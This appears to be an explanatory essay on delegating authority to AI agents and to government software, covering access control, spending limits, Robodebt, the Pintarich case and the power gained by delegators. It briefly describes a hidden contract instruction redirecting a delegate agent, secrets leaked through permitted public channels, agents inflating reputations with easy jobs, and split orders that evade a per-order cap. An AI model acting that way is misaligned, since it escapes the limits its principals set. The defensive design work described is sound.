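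| What Priya wants | As an instruction to the model | As a limit that a system enforces |
|---|---|---|
| No order above $500 | "Never spend more than $500 on an order" | The card issuer declines larger payments |
| Known suppliers only | "Use our usual suppliers" | The card works only with listed suppliers |
| Her approval for furniture | "Check with Priya before buying furniture" | The ordering system holds the order until she signs in and approves it |
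| A record of purchases | "Keep a note of what you buy" | The ordering system logs every order itself |

A log can't stop an agent from acting, but the ordering system's log at least doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work. At approval points, people can block an action before it happens, though South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them.

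Another weakness of approval is that Priya sees only the plan the agent has chosen. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that has to write a report from company records. It could process the approved records on the firm's own computer, or it could fetch a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. If the agent picks the second plan, every permission it requests may be necessary for that plan, even though it could write the report without sending any records outside the firm. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent should first look for a good enough plan within the permissions it already has.

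### Roles and access tokens

Most organisations control their computer systems with **role-based access**, in which an administrator attaches permissions to a role and then assigns the role to people. Priya's firm might let anyone with the "purchaser" role place orders, add suppliers and change suppliers' bank details. A human purchaser will need most of these permissions over a year. An agent that buys printer paper needs only to place orders, but giving it the role would also let it add suppliers and change their bank details.

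A **delegated access token** can give narrower access than a password. South and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants her online calendar to show her flights. She could give the calendar company her airline password, but then the company could also cancel her trip. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, she logs in to the airline herself and approves the request, and the calendar company receives a token that lets it read her itinerary, even while she is offline. The token is like a hotel key card, which opens one room until checkout and can be cancelled without changing the locks.

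A token can still be broader than the authority behind it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, but then issues the agent a token that permits sending mail. The mail service correctly verifies that the token is genuine, but it has no information about the user's restrictions, so it would deliver the summary, or anything else, to Bob.

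### The subset rule

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, so permissions have to travel down a delegation chain. If P1 is the set of things a delegator may do and P2 is the set of things its delegate may do for it, the basic rule is

P2 ⊆ P1,

which means that everything in P2 must also be in P1. If Priya may read the catalogue, place orders and view invoices, her agent might get the first two, and a price-comparison agent working for it might get only the first. Applied at every step, the rule gives P3 ⊆ P2 ⊆ P1 and so on, and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves by induction that authority can then only shrink along the chain.

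The same idea applies to limits on time and budget. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a delegate's permission can't outlast the delegator's, and its budget can't exceed what the delegator has left. *Mandato* (2026) extends the rule to approval, so if Priya's agent needs her confirmation for an order, it can't pass the order to another agent that could place it without her confirmation.

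Without the rule, people could use agents to get information they aren't allowed to see. For example, Priya isn't allowed to see salaries. She asks her agent whether temporary staff would be cheaper than overtime, and it passes the question to the finance department's agent, whose account can read the payroll. The finance agent sends back a table of what her colleagues earn, which it has permission to read but she doesn't.

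The computer scientist Norm Hardy named this problem the **confused deputy** in 1988. A deputy with its own authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The deputy may simply have lost track of whose authority it was using, like a caretaker who unlocks an office for a confident visitor. AI agents are especially vulnerable because a request from Priya and a sentence in a supplier's brochure both reach the model as text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that an agent needs both a valid credential and the right principal's authorisation for the particular action.

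*Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by computing, at each step, the overlap between what the delegator may do and what the delegate's role allows. If R2 is the set of permissions the finance agent's role allows, the agent's permissions while working for Priya are P1 ∩ R2, which excludes the payroll. The check needs a trustworthy record of who is working for whom. In *AgentCap* (2026), each delegator signs its link in the delegation chain, and the system checks every signature back to the original grant before allowing an action.

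It can be hard to decide whether one permission is narrower than another. *AOS* gives an easy case, in which permission to read customer case 123 is narrower than permission to read all support records. But "order from Hartley's" is narrower than "order stationery" only if Hartley's sells only stationery. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) acknowledges that such comparisons remain specific to each field, so someone who knows what Hartley's sells has to write them down.

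### Keeping the permission and losing the purpose

A chain can satisfy the subset rule and still misuse data. Suppose Priya's firm lets her agent read staff home addresses so that it can have desk chairs delivered. The agent passes the addresses to a second agent that plans delivery routes. The second agent also has instructions to look for savings, and it uses the addresses to recommend which staff should give up working from home. Both agents had permission to read the addresses, but the firm had given that permission only for delivering the chairs.

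*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which each delegate's permission includes a stated purpose as well as a list of permitted data, actions and destinations. Both the purpose and the list can only narrow when one agent delegates to another. For example, an agent that summarises a contract can hand the formatting to a second agent, whose purpose is then limited to formatting the summary and which can send its work only back to the user. If a sentence hidden in the contract tells the second agent to send the text elsewhere, the software refuses because that destination isn't on the agent's list.

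The software only compares labels, however, and can't detect a delegate's intent. A route-planning agent will pass if it labels every action "chair delivery". Tran-Truong and colleagues don't claim to infer intent from free text. They also prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends can't prevent leaks through a destination that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can see. For example, an agent that is allowed to post comments on a public website can post a secret there.

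Permissions can also last longer than the task. Many systems put jobs in a queue, so an agent may start work after Priya has cancelled the order that required it. In *DelegateGuard*, cancelling one grant cancels every grant made under it.

A task can drift from its original purpose as each agent restates it for the next, even if nobody's permissions change. Priya asks for cheaper paper, her agent asks another to reduce spending on paper, and a third cancels the standing order. Tomašev and colleagues connect this with Barnard's zone of indifference. A model complies with any request that doesn't trigger its safety rules, so in a long chain each agent can pass on a slightly altered task without considering whether it still makes sense. They want agents to question requests that are technically safe but ambiguous in context. That seems right, but Priya won't keep an agent that questions every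 order of envelopes, so someone has to decide how uncertain an agent should be before it asks.

### Forty orders of $499

If Priya's agent has a card whose only limit is that it declines any order above $500, the agent can place 40 orders of $499 each and spend $19,960. The card issuer checks each order against the limit and approves it, as Priya asked, but nobody has authorised the total. This could happen without the agent trying to evade the limit, for example if it found a large discount on chairs.

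Priya could also limit the agent's total spending to $5,000 in any 30 days, which would stop it after ten such orders. A limit of $5,000 per calendar month would be weaker, because the agent could place ten orders on 31 March and ten more on 1 April, spending $9,980 in two days.

If the agent hands the buying to two others, it can give each of them the same $5,000 limit it has. This satisfies the subset rule, which only compares each delegate's permissions with those of the agent that appointed it, but together the two delegates can spend $10,000. *AOS* therefore requires that the delegates' combined budgets stay within what the delegator has left.

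Priya could give each buyer $2,500, or let them draw on one balance. Zhou and Zhang point out that with a shared balance, the system must check and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise both buyers can see that $499 is left and each can spend it.

**Repeated orders.** Sometimes a supplier's website fails to respond, and the agent can't tell whether its order went through. The standard remedy is to give the order an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the supplier can recognise a duplicate. A conventional program would send the identical order again. Zhou and Zhang note that an AI agent may instead try another supplier or split the order in two, and the new orders won't match the old identifier. The system should keep the first $499 reserved until someone establishes what happened to the original order.

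Priya can add a list of suppliers, set the permission to expire on 31 December, and require her approval once a day's orders pass $1,000. She can also revoke the permission at any time, but this won't cancel an order that a supplier has already accepted.

The mandate now lets the agents spend up to $500 an order and a combined $5,000 in any 30 days. They can buy only from listed suppliers, until the end of the year, and need Priya's approval on busy days. A computer system can enforce all of this if it has a record of every order. In *Bounded Agents*, the surrounding infrastructure keeps the running totals, including totals for irreversible actions, so that an agent can't negotiate its own ceiling. But those ceilings apply to a single session, and Priya's limit has to last longer. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name bounds on totals as one of the two main remaining gaps.

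Some of what Priya means is still missing. The agent could sign a three-year subscription at $40 a month, which commits the firm to $1,440, but the card issuer would see only a $40 payment. It could buy toner for a printer that the firm is about to replace. Four $499 orders to one supplier might meet four separate needs, or they might be parts of a single $1,996 desk. A rule that adds together all orders to the same supplier on the same day would catch the split purchase, but it would also block orders for separate needs on a busy day.

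Priya could write a rule for each of these once she had thought of it. But Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, call it impossibly costly to anticipate every scenario in a task specification, which is the same problem that makes contracts incomplete. She wants the agent to buy what the office needs and not waste money. She can put that in the written instructions, and a good model will probably make sense of it, but a card issuer can't decline a payment because it is wasteful.

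### What exists and what is still a proposal

South and colleagues propose extending OAuth so that an agent carries proof of its authority. One token identifies the user and a second describes the agent. The user signs a third, the **delegation token**, which links the two and states what the agent may do and until when. A service could then check whom the agent is acting for before giving it access, and could learn about the agent's limitations. Their example is an agent that helps a doctor with diagnoses but can't process video. A patient portal that treats the agent as a doctor will show it a video assessment it can't use.

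They also suggest turning plain language into enforceable rules by having a language model draft each rule and the user check it. In their example, a user gives an agent access to a project's files but not to its financial folders, and the model writes a rule that denies access to "financials2023". The user should check this draft because a folder for 2024 might need a separate rule.

A delegation credential does a similar job without relying on one central identity provider. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), the credential specifies an owner, an agent, a permission, and a start and end time. For example, Alice lets a trading agent trade up to $50,000 for 30 days. Before each trade, the software checks that Alice owns the agent, that she granted the permission, that the period is still running and that she hasn't revoked the permission. None of these checks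 counts earlier trades, so unless someone adds a running total, the agent could exceed Alice's $50,000 limit over several trades, the same problem as with Priya's $500 limit.

The design does deal carefully with revocation. Any trade above $10,000 waits about 13 minutes so that a cancellation has time to take effect. If the agent loses someone else's money, the credential can show that Alice is liable, but Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that it can't make her pay more than any collateral locked in beforehand.

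**Signed payment mandates** tie the user's consent to a particular purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the signature covers the contents of the transaction and no longer matches if someone alters the order. OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that lets merchants verify an agent. Signatures alone wouldn't have caught Priya's agent, because all 40 orders could have carried valid ones. *Provable Authority* proposes checking each transaction against the organisation's record of who may approve what, and reserving the amount against both the single-order limit and the total. The system would then issue a credential that works once.

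The broadest scheme is *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in February 2026. Agents would hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For sensitive work, such as anything in healthcare, they would have access only during the task, with human approval where appropriate. Separate permissions would govern which powers an agent may pass on, because an agent that can do a job well may be bad at judging which others can do it. If an agent began to behave suspiciously, the system would cancel its access tokens all the way down the chain of delegation.

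Priya often can't watch an agent that her own agent has delegated work to, so in this scheme her agent would monitor it and send her a signed report. She would then depend on her agent's ability to check another agent's work, and Tomašev and colleagues propose that a third party certify that ability. They would also give agents reputations, though they admit that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only easy jobs. Human contractors do this too, but a client can usually ask other people about them.

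These mechanisms are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Roles, OAuth tokens, and permission rules in products such as Claude Code | In use |
| Authorisation under the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol | Emerging standards, according to Zhou and Zhang |
| The payment protocols from Google, OpenAI and Stripe, and Visa | Published industry protocols |
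| *DelegateGuard*, by Tran-Truong and colleagues | Research prototype |
| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues), delegation credentials (Ramil and colleagues) and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev and colleagues) | Proposals on paper |

Publishing a protocol doesn't mean that many shops or banks accept it, and a proposal may build on something that already works. For instance, Ramil and colleagues build on a credential format that became a formal web standard in May 2025. The emerging standards for agents specify how a service recognises an agent and what broad permissions the agent has, but leave limits on particular actions to other mechanisms.

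Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action by an agent to be traceable to a person, to stay within what that person delegated, and to be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. Priya could get a card limit and a list of approved suppliers today, but she would probably have to commission software herself to cap the combined spending of several agents or to check what they use her colleagues' addresses for.

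## What happens when a computer program uses a public official's power?

Priya's firm can let an agent buy stationery on any terms the firm likes, because the money is its own. A public official has less freedom, because Parliament gave the power he uses to a particular office for particular purposes, and it doesn't belong to him or his department. Australian tax law, for example, lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel interest on late tax, but usually only if the Commissioner is satisfied that certain circumstances exist, such as a delay that wasn't the taxpayer's fault.

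No commissioner could read every request personally, so the law allows the Commissioner to delegate the power to deputies, who authorise staff to use it in their names. Whoever makes the decision takes on the duties that come with the power. They must consider the actual request, weigh what the statute makes relevant, and in many cases give reasons. They may follow a general policy but must remain willing to hear why a case is different, or a court can set the decision aside. These duties matter more in government than in a shop because people can't switch to a different tax office.

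### From the caseworker to the system designer

Much official discretion used to belong to the staff who met the public. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, and argued in 1980 that the everyday choices of welfare workers, teachers and police officers in effect made policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, used Dutch student grants and traffic fines to describe how computers had moved those choices away from these staff.

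At first, caseworkers dealt with people directly and decided from a paper file. Bovens and Zouridis called the next stage a **screen-level bureaucracy**. Staff still handled cases, but they typed answers into a program that set the questions and often produced the result. In a **system-level bureaucracy**, hardly anyone handles individual cases. For example, a camera photographs a speeding car, and software identifies the owner from the number plate and sends the fine. The remaining staff build the system, manage it or deal with complaints.

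When a program decides cases, its designer has to interpret the law in advance. Dutch students who lived away from their parents, for example, received a larger grant. Suppose a student rents a room but sleeps at her parents' house four nights a week. A caseworker could ask her about it, but a designer has to choose a test, such as the address in the municipal register, and that test then applies to every student in the country. Bovens and Zouridis saw a benefit in this, because a caseworker's moods and dislikes no longer affect the grant, but they worried about rigid results in unusual cases. They also worried that legislatures and courts had designed their checks for officials who decide cases, and had few ways to supervise the people who turn a statute into a decision tree.

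Programmers can also change the law by accident. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron, describes a benefits system in Colorado in which programmers had mistranslated at least 900 rules into code. One error denied medical cover to people with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. But nobody had published, debated or enacted these limits, so a patient who lost her cover couldn't look them up.

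Caseworkers misread rules too, but they tend to make different mistakes from one another, and the inconsistency gives somebody a chance to notice. Citron wanted agencies to make their code public, test it before using it, and have each system record the rules it applied in every case. She also thought agencies should not use software for decisions that require real discretion.

### How averaging invents a debt

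The Colorado limits were mistakes, but in Australia, officials put a new rule into software after government lawyers had advised in 2014 that existing law didn't support it. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and looked for welfare recipients who had earned more than they declared. As The Daily Aus explains in *‘Crude and cruel’*, the scheme checked the income people had reported each fortnight against their annual income in tax records.

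Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but a year's total doesn't show when someone earned the money. The scheme therefore used **income averaging**, which spreads the total evenly over the period of employment in the tax record.

Suppose Dana, a stage technician, is employed by one company all year. The benefit is $500 a fortnight. She can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for each dollar above that. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The company has no shifts for her in the first half of the year, so she claims the benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. In the second half she goes on tour, earns $2,000 a fortnight and does not claim the benefit.

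| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's real earnings per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Her earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | $500 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on the averaged earnings | $50 | None claimed |

Dana's tax record shows $26,000, or $1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. On earnings of $1,000, she would lose half of $900, or $450, from her benefit each fortnight and keep $50. On these figures, she was due only $650 over the first half of the year but received $6,500. The software therefore calculates a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

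Someone who earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight and hid it would have the same tax record as Dana, but would actually owe $5,850. A mismatch is therefore a fair reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to have steady pay.

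Staff had used income averaging before the software was introduced. Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister, calls it a "longstanding practice" in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026). But staff could also investigate a mismatch themselves, whereas the new system applied averaging automatically whenever a recipient failed to supply better information.

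### Who had to prove the debt

Under the older process, a compliance officer who saw a mismatch could use the department's legal powers to obtain payslips from the employer. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and confirm or correct the income figure. Some of the pay was more than five years old. If the recipient didn't reply, or no longer had the payslips, the software averaged the annual total and calculated a debt.

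The law required the department to establish that a debt existed before recovering it, but in practice Dana had to prove that she owed nothing. This reversal saved the department most of the work, so the number of cases rose. Staff had carried out about 20,000 of these checks a year. According to press reports from the turn of 2017, the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly 50 times as many, though not every letter led to a debt.

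The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The total number of victims depends on who is counted. Bill Shorten, the responsible minister in 2023, put it at 433,000, while the prime minister's office gave a figure above 500,000.

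In 2017 Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits agency, took $11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices testified at the later inquiry, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

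### The warnings

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services ran the payments and proposed the new system, while Social Services handled the law and policy. In early 2015, Social Services was raising concerns about averaging. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the system wouldn't involve it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that he knew averaging would be central to the system and intended to mislead the officials. The report didn't find that he intended to mislead the cabinet committee that approved the money.

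Staff and tribunal members objected after the letters went out. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in 2017 that the system was claiming money people didn't owe. That March, Terry Carney, a law professer who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. Other members made similar rulings, but the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. The department could accept each loss without appealing and go on averaging everyone else's income.

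The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also began an inquiry in early 2017. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first reply. In its second reply, the department claimed that Human Services had since changed how it would use averaging and that the advice was about a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson knew these statements were misleading. The Ombudsman was what Bovens calls a forum, with the power to ask questions, but received a false account.

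In 2018 an outside law firm advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the Commonwealth conceded that averaging alone hadn't established her debt.

None of these people needed to understand the software to see the problem, because the rule was simple enough to check on paper, as several lawyers did. Robodebt therefore suggests that officials can hide unlawful decisions behind a simple algorithm, and is only weak evidence that complicated algorithms hide them.

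### Consequences for officials and recipients

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It needed 303 hours of hearings, 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents to establish who had known what, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes its finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

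In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the anti-corruption commission thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and couldn't impose a sanction. It reconsidered after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest, and it began investigating on 4 April 2025, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

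On 11 March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) announced that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. ACOSS (2026), a welfare organisation, noted that the commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. The commission referred nobody to prosecutors. Withnell and Wilson had made crucial admissions when investigators questioned them, but the law doesn't allow a criminal court to use those admissions against them. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the law gives this protection in return for letting investigators compel answers. The rule made punishment less likely, but it also helped Australians learn a good deal about what the two had done.

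The public service ran its own disciplinary process and reported in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It had limited power over people who had already left, and the Royal Commission had recommended changing the law so that a formal declaration could still be made against them.

Recipients have done somewhat better. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and settled a class action, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024). The settlement included $112 million in compensation, on top of refunds. Evidence from the inquiries later prompted an appeal, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to the court's approval. Split equally among all 433,000 people, that would be about $1,100 each.

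### Treating a computer's output as an official's decision

Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the secretary of the department arrange for computer programs to make any decision that the secretary may make. The law then treats the program's decision as the secretary's own, which lawyers call **deeming**. Because of this section, Robodebt's lawyers never had to argue that a program could hold an official's power. Australia's migration and business-names laws contain similar provisions.

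Deeming gives a recipient somebody to appeal against. Without it, she might have a demand for $5,850 and no decision by anyone entitled to make one. But deeming doesn't expand the secretary's power. The secretary couldn't lawfully have raised Dana's debt by averaging her income by hand, so a program couldn't do it for the secretary either. Deeming also doesn't make anyone consider her case. Some safeguards are possible. For example, the Migration Act lets the minister replace certain computer-made decisions with more favourable ones if the program wasn't working properly.

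The effect of deeming a program's decision to be an official's is less clear where a statute requires the official to be "satisfied" of something. A program can check whether a form includes a doctor's letter, but it doesn't form an opinion about whether the letter is convincing. A legislature could say that the program's output counts as satisfaction too, but that would remove the judgment the word was meant to require.

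### A letter that nobody had decided to write

Unless a law treats a computer's output as an official's decision, the output may not legally count as a decision. The Federal Court of Australia reached that conclusion in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who spoke to Pintarich by telephone. Celantano noted that the office wanted the tax paid "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge". Pintarich remembered him saying that after payment "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for the terms in writing to show his bank.

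Celantano entered some details into one of the system's hundreds of templates for bulk letters. A letter then went out in a deputy commissioner's name without Celantano reading it. The letter said the tax office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, about $17,000 more than the tax, and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. The bank relied on the letter in lending Pintarich money, and he paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest, which by May 2015 came to $344,604.90.

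Pintarich argued that the office had used its power to cancel the interest when it sent the letter, and couldn't use that power again to reach a worse result for him. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter naturally meant his payment would clear the whole debt, but they disagreed about whether anyone had decided that.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, in the majority, held that a decision to cancel the interest needed "a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion". The letter met only the second requirement. Celantano had agreed to a date for payment, but he hadn't considered the request about interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel more than $75,000, a limit set only by internal policy, and this mistake helped to show that he hadn't made up his mind. The judges accepted that people might think the result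 unfair, but they considered the facts unusual and unlikely to recur often. They also noted that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter didn't reflect a real conclusion.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the requirement that a decision involve a mental process was fast becoming "an artefact of the past". Government departments already made decisions in bulk by computer, with people involved only if someone asked for a review. He would have asked whether the conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it to be a decision. The letter met that test because Celantano was doing his job, he had the authority, and nothing warned Pintarich that the letter was a mistake. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. A letter from someone with no conceivable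 power, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher, would still not count as a decision.

The majority's rule makes some sense. A clerk's keyboard error shouldn't necessarily cost the public $335,000, and Pintarich kept receiving statements showing interest. There were also other ways to protect him. The tax office could have argued that a decision existed but was invalid, though it chose not to. Pintarich could have argued that the letter was a contract or a promise he had relied on, but he raised those points too late for the court to hear them.

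Even so, Kerr's approach fits automated government better. The majority's test depends on what was in an official's mind, and the agency holds nearly all the evidence about that, while the citizen has only the letter. If an agency can disown a letter because the person who produced it wasn't thinking, it benefits from having its staff think less. When software handles the whole matter, nobody reaches a conclusion, even if the output is correct. Unless a statute deems the output to be a decision, recipients can't safely rely on a favourable answer and may struggle to challenge a bad one.

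On 17 October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. In a commentary published by The Tax Institute (2018), the writer found the "legal niceties" of what counts as a decision interesting but of little practical help in running a modern tax system.

### The case for automating

Officials can be as inconsistent and prejudiced as shop managers. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on bail cases from New York City, where judges decide who stays in jail before trial. They estimated that following the model could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These results are hypothetical because no judge followed the model, but they suggest that judges misread which defendants posed the greatest risk.

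Software is also faster. A student who needs a grant to pay September's rent is better off with an automatic answer in August than with a thoughtful one in November. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that algorithms are also often, though not always, easier to explain and repair than human decision-makers. If an agency has been using the wrong income limit, a programmer can remove it from the software for everybody, but 40 of 500 caseworkers may go on applying it even after they are retrained.

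These benefits depend on the rule being lawful and on somebody wanting to hear about errors. Robodebt was quick, consistent and free of personal animosity. If anyone in charge had asked, a programmer could have switched off the averaging once Carney had ruled against it.

### When an official may hand over a decision

Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, asks when people who govern AI should let AI systems do some of the governing, for instance by setting the level of risk at which a developer must test a model. He draws on American administrative law, which grew out of the problem of giving power to a delegate that knows more than its supervisors and may not share their aims. A legislature faces this problem when it sets up an expert agency, and so does a department when it buys a scoring system it can't fully inspect.

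He starts with the scope of the power. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and be especially explicit when it delegates a question of great importance. By analogy, a principal should delegate to AI for specific and limited purposes, and should reserve some matters for people or for AI under close human supervision. His examples of reserved matters include thresholds for critical risks and the military use of autonomous AI.

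How a delegate decides also matters, because a supervisor may not be able to judge the decision on its merits. An American court often can't tell whether an agency has set the right limit for a chemical, but it can check whether the agency looked at all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than plausible ones invented afterwards. Caputo would require the same of AI systems, and would also require them to consider comments from the public, who often know things the expert doesn't.

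Welfare recipients would have known, for instance, that casual workers don't earn the same amount every fortnight. The Royal Commission recommended consulting advocacy groups before changing the social security system. Robodebt would have failed Caputo's other tests too. The statute supplied a clear principle, income in each fortnight, but the software applied a different one. Wilson gave the Ombudsman reasons that she knew were misleading.

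The requirement to give true reasons is the hardest to apply to AI. A court can call an official as a witness and compare her testimony with her emails, but it can't check a language model's stated reasons in the same way. Caputo hopes that inspecting a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning will eventually give better assurance than courts get from human agencies. That may happen, but officials who must explain a refusal soon can't rely on it. For decisions about individuals, it is safer to use software whose rule a court can read, or to have an official reach the conclusion and write the reasons herself. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and offers no formula for deciding which cases qualify.

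Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission asked the government to consider a single legal framework with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and rules open to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit the systems. The anti-corruption investigators reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Public consultation on the framework closed in January 2025, but by early November 2026 the government had given no date for a draft, according to the Vietnamese news service Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

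Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people when a computer has made a decision about them, explain the basis for the decision and offer a review. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill in November. That month the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research body, criticised a tool the government uses to set how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates what they need, and the assessors who use it aren't allowed to correct the result.

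## Why does delegation to software increase the power of whoever delegates?

The assessors who use Australia's home-care tool can't correct its result, so whoever set the tool's rules decides how much care each older person gets. A minister who wanted that much control over human assessors would have to hire enough of them, tell them all what to do, and rely on them to do it.

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar defines one person as having power over another if she can make his life go better or worse, change his options, or influence what he believes and wants. He measures this power by its degree (how large the effects are), its scope (how much of someone's life it covers) and its concentration (how many people are subject to one person). He calls automated systems "force multipliers" because they let fewer people have bigger effects on more of other people's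 choices.

Delegating to software can increase the delegator's power in at least five ways. Software decision-makers are cheap to copy and very fast, and one instruction can change all their decisions at once. Software also lets one person direct more workers, and it can remove the need for subordinates who might refuse an order, delay it or report it.

### Copying

Suppose a benefits agency has to decide 20,000 claims a day and a caseworker can decide 20. The agency has to recruit, train and pay 1,000 caseworkers. If a program applies the same rules instead, the agency needs only enough computers to run it.

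Copying also lets an organisation make decisions it would never have paid people to make. Employers could always have hired people to read their staff's messages, but few could afford to. Lazar notes that businesses can now set office software to scan employees' communications for breaches of the rules. This extends the employer's power to conversations it previously left alone.

Fixed rules and scores can copy only the parts of a job that somebody can write down or measure. AI systems that can do open-ended work would remove much of that limit. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) expect the largest AI company to have computers capable of about 10²³ operations a second by 2030, while estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers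 at once. Each could work all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American worker.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and the efficiency is an assumption. But even a million copies would outnumber most armies. A company could also afford to spend a lot on training one system, since every copy would have the same skills, although the copies would also share the same blind spots.

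### Speed

The number of wrong decisions that a delegate makes before somebody stops it is

decisions per day × days until someone halts it × share of decisions that are wrong.

A caseworker who makes 20 decisions a day and gets 5% of them wrong makes 10 wrong decisions in ten days. A system with the same error rate that makes 20,000 decisions a day makes 10,000 wrong ones in the same time. To limit the system to 10 wrong decisions, the agency would have to stop it within about 14 minutes if it runs round the clock.

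One person's mistake or malice can put a bad rule into software and harm 10,000 people. An office of 1,000 caseworkers would also make 10,000 wrong decisions in ten days, so comparing the software with a single caseworker slightly overstates the difference, but the caseworkers' errors have many different causes.

People may notice a fast system's errors sooner, because if it sends a wrong letter to 1,000 people a day, some of them will complain. That helps only if somebody stops the system. Robodebt kept running for more than two years after a compliance officer and tribunal members objected to it.

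*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the SEC, the US markets regulator, about a program that the American stockbroker Knight Capital used to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The program still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This function had originally stopped trading once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter it relied on and never retested it. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server therefore ran the old function, which no longer stopped trading when an order was filled.

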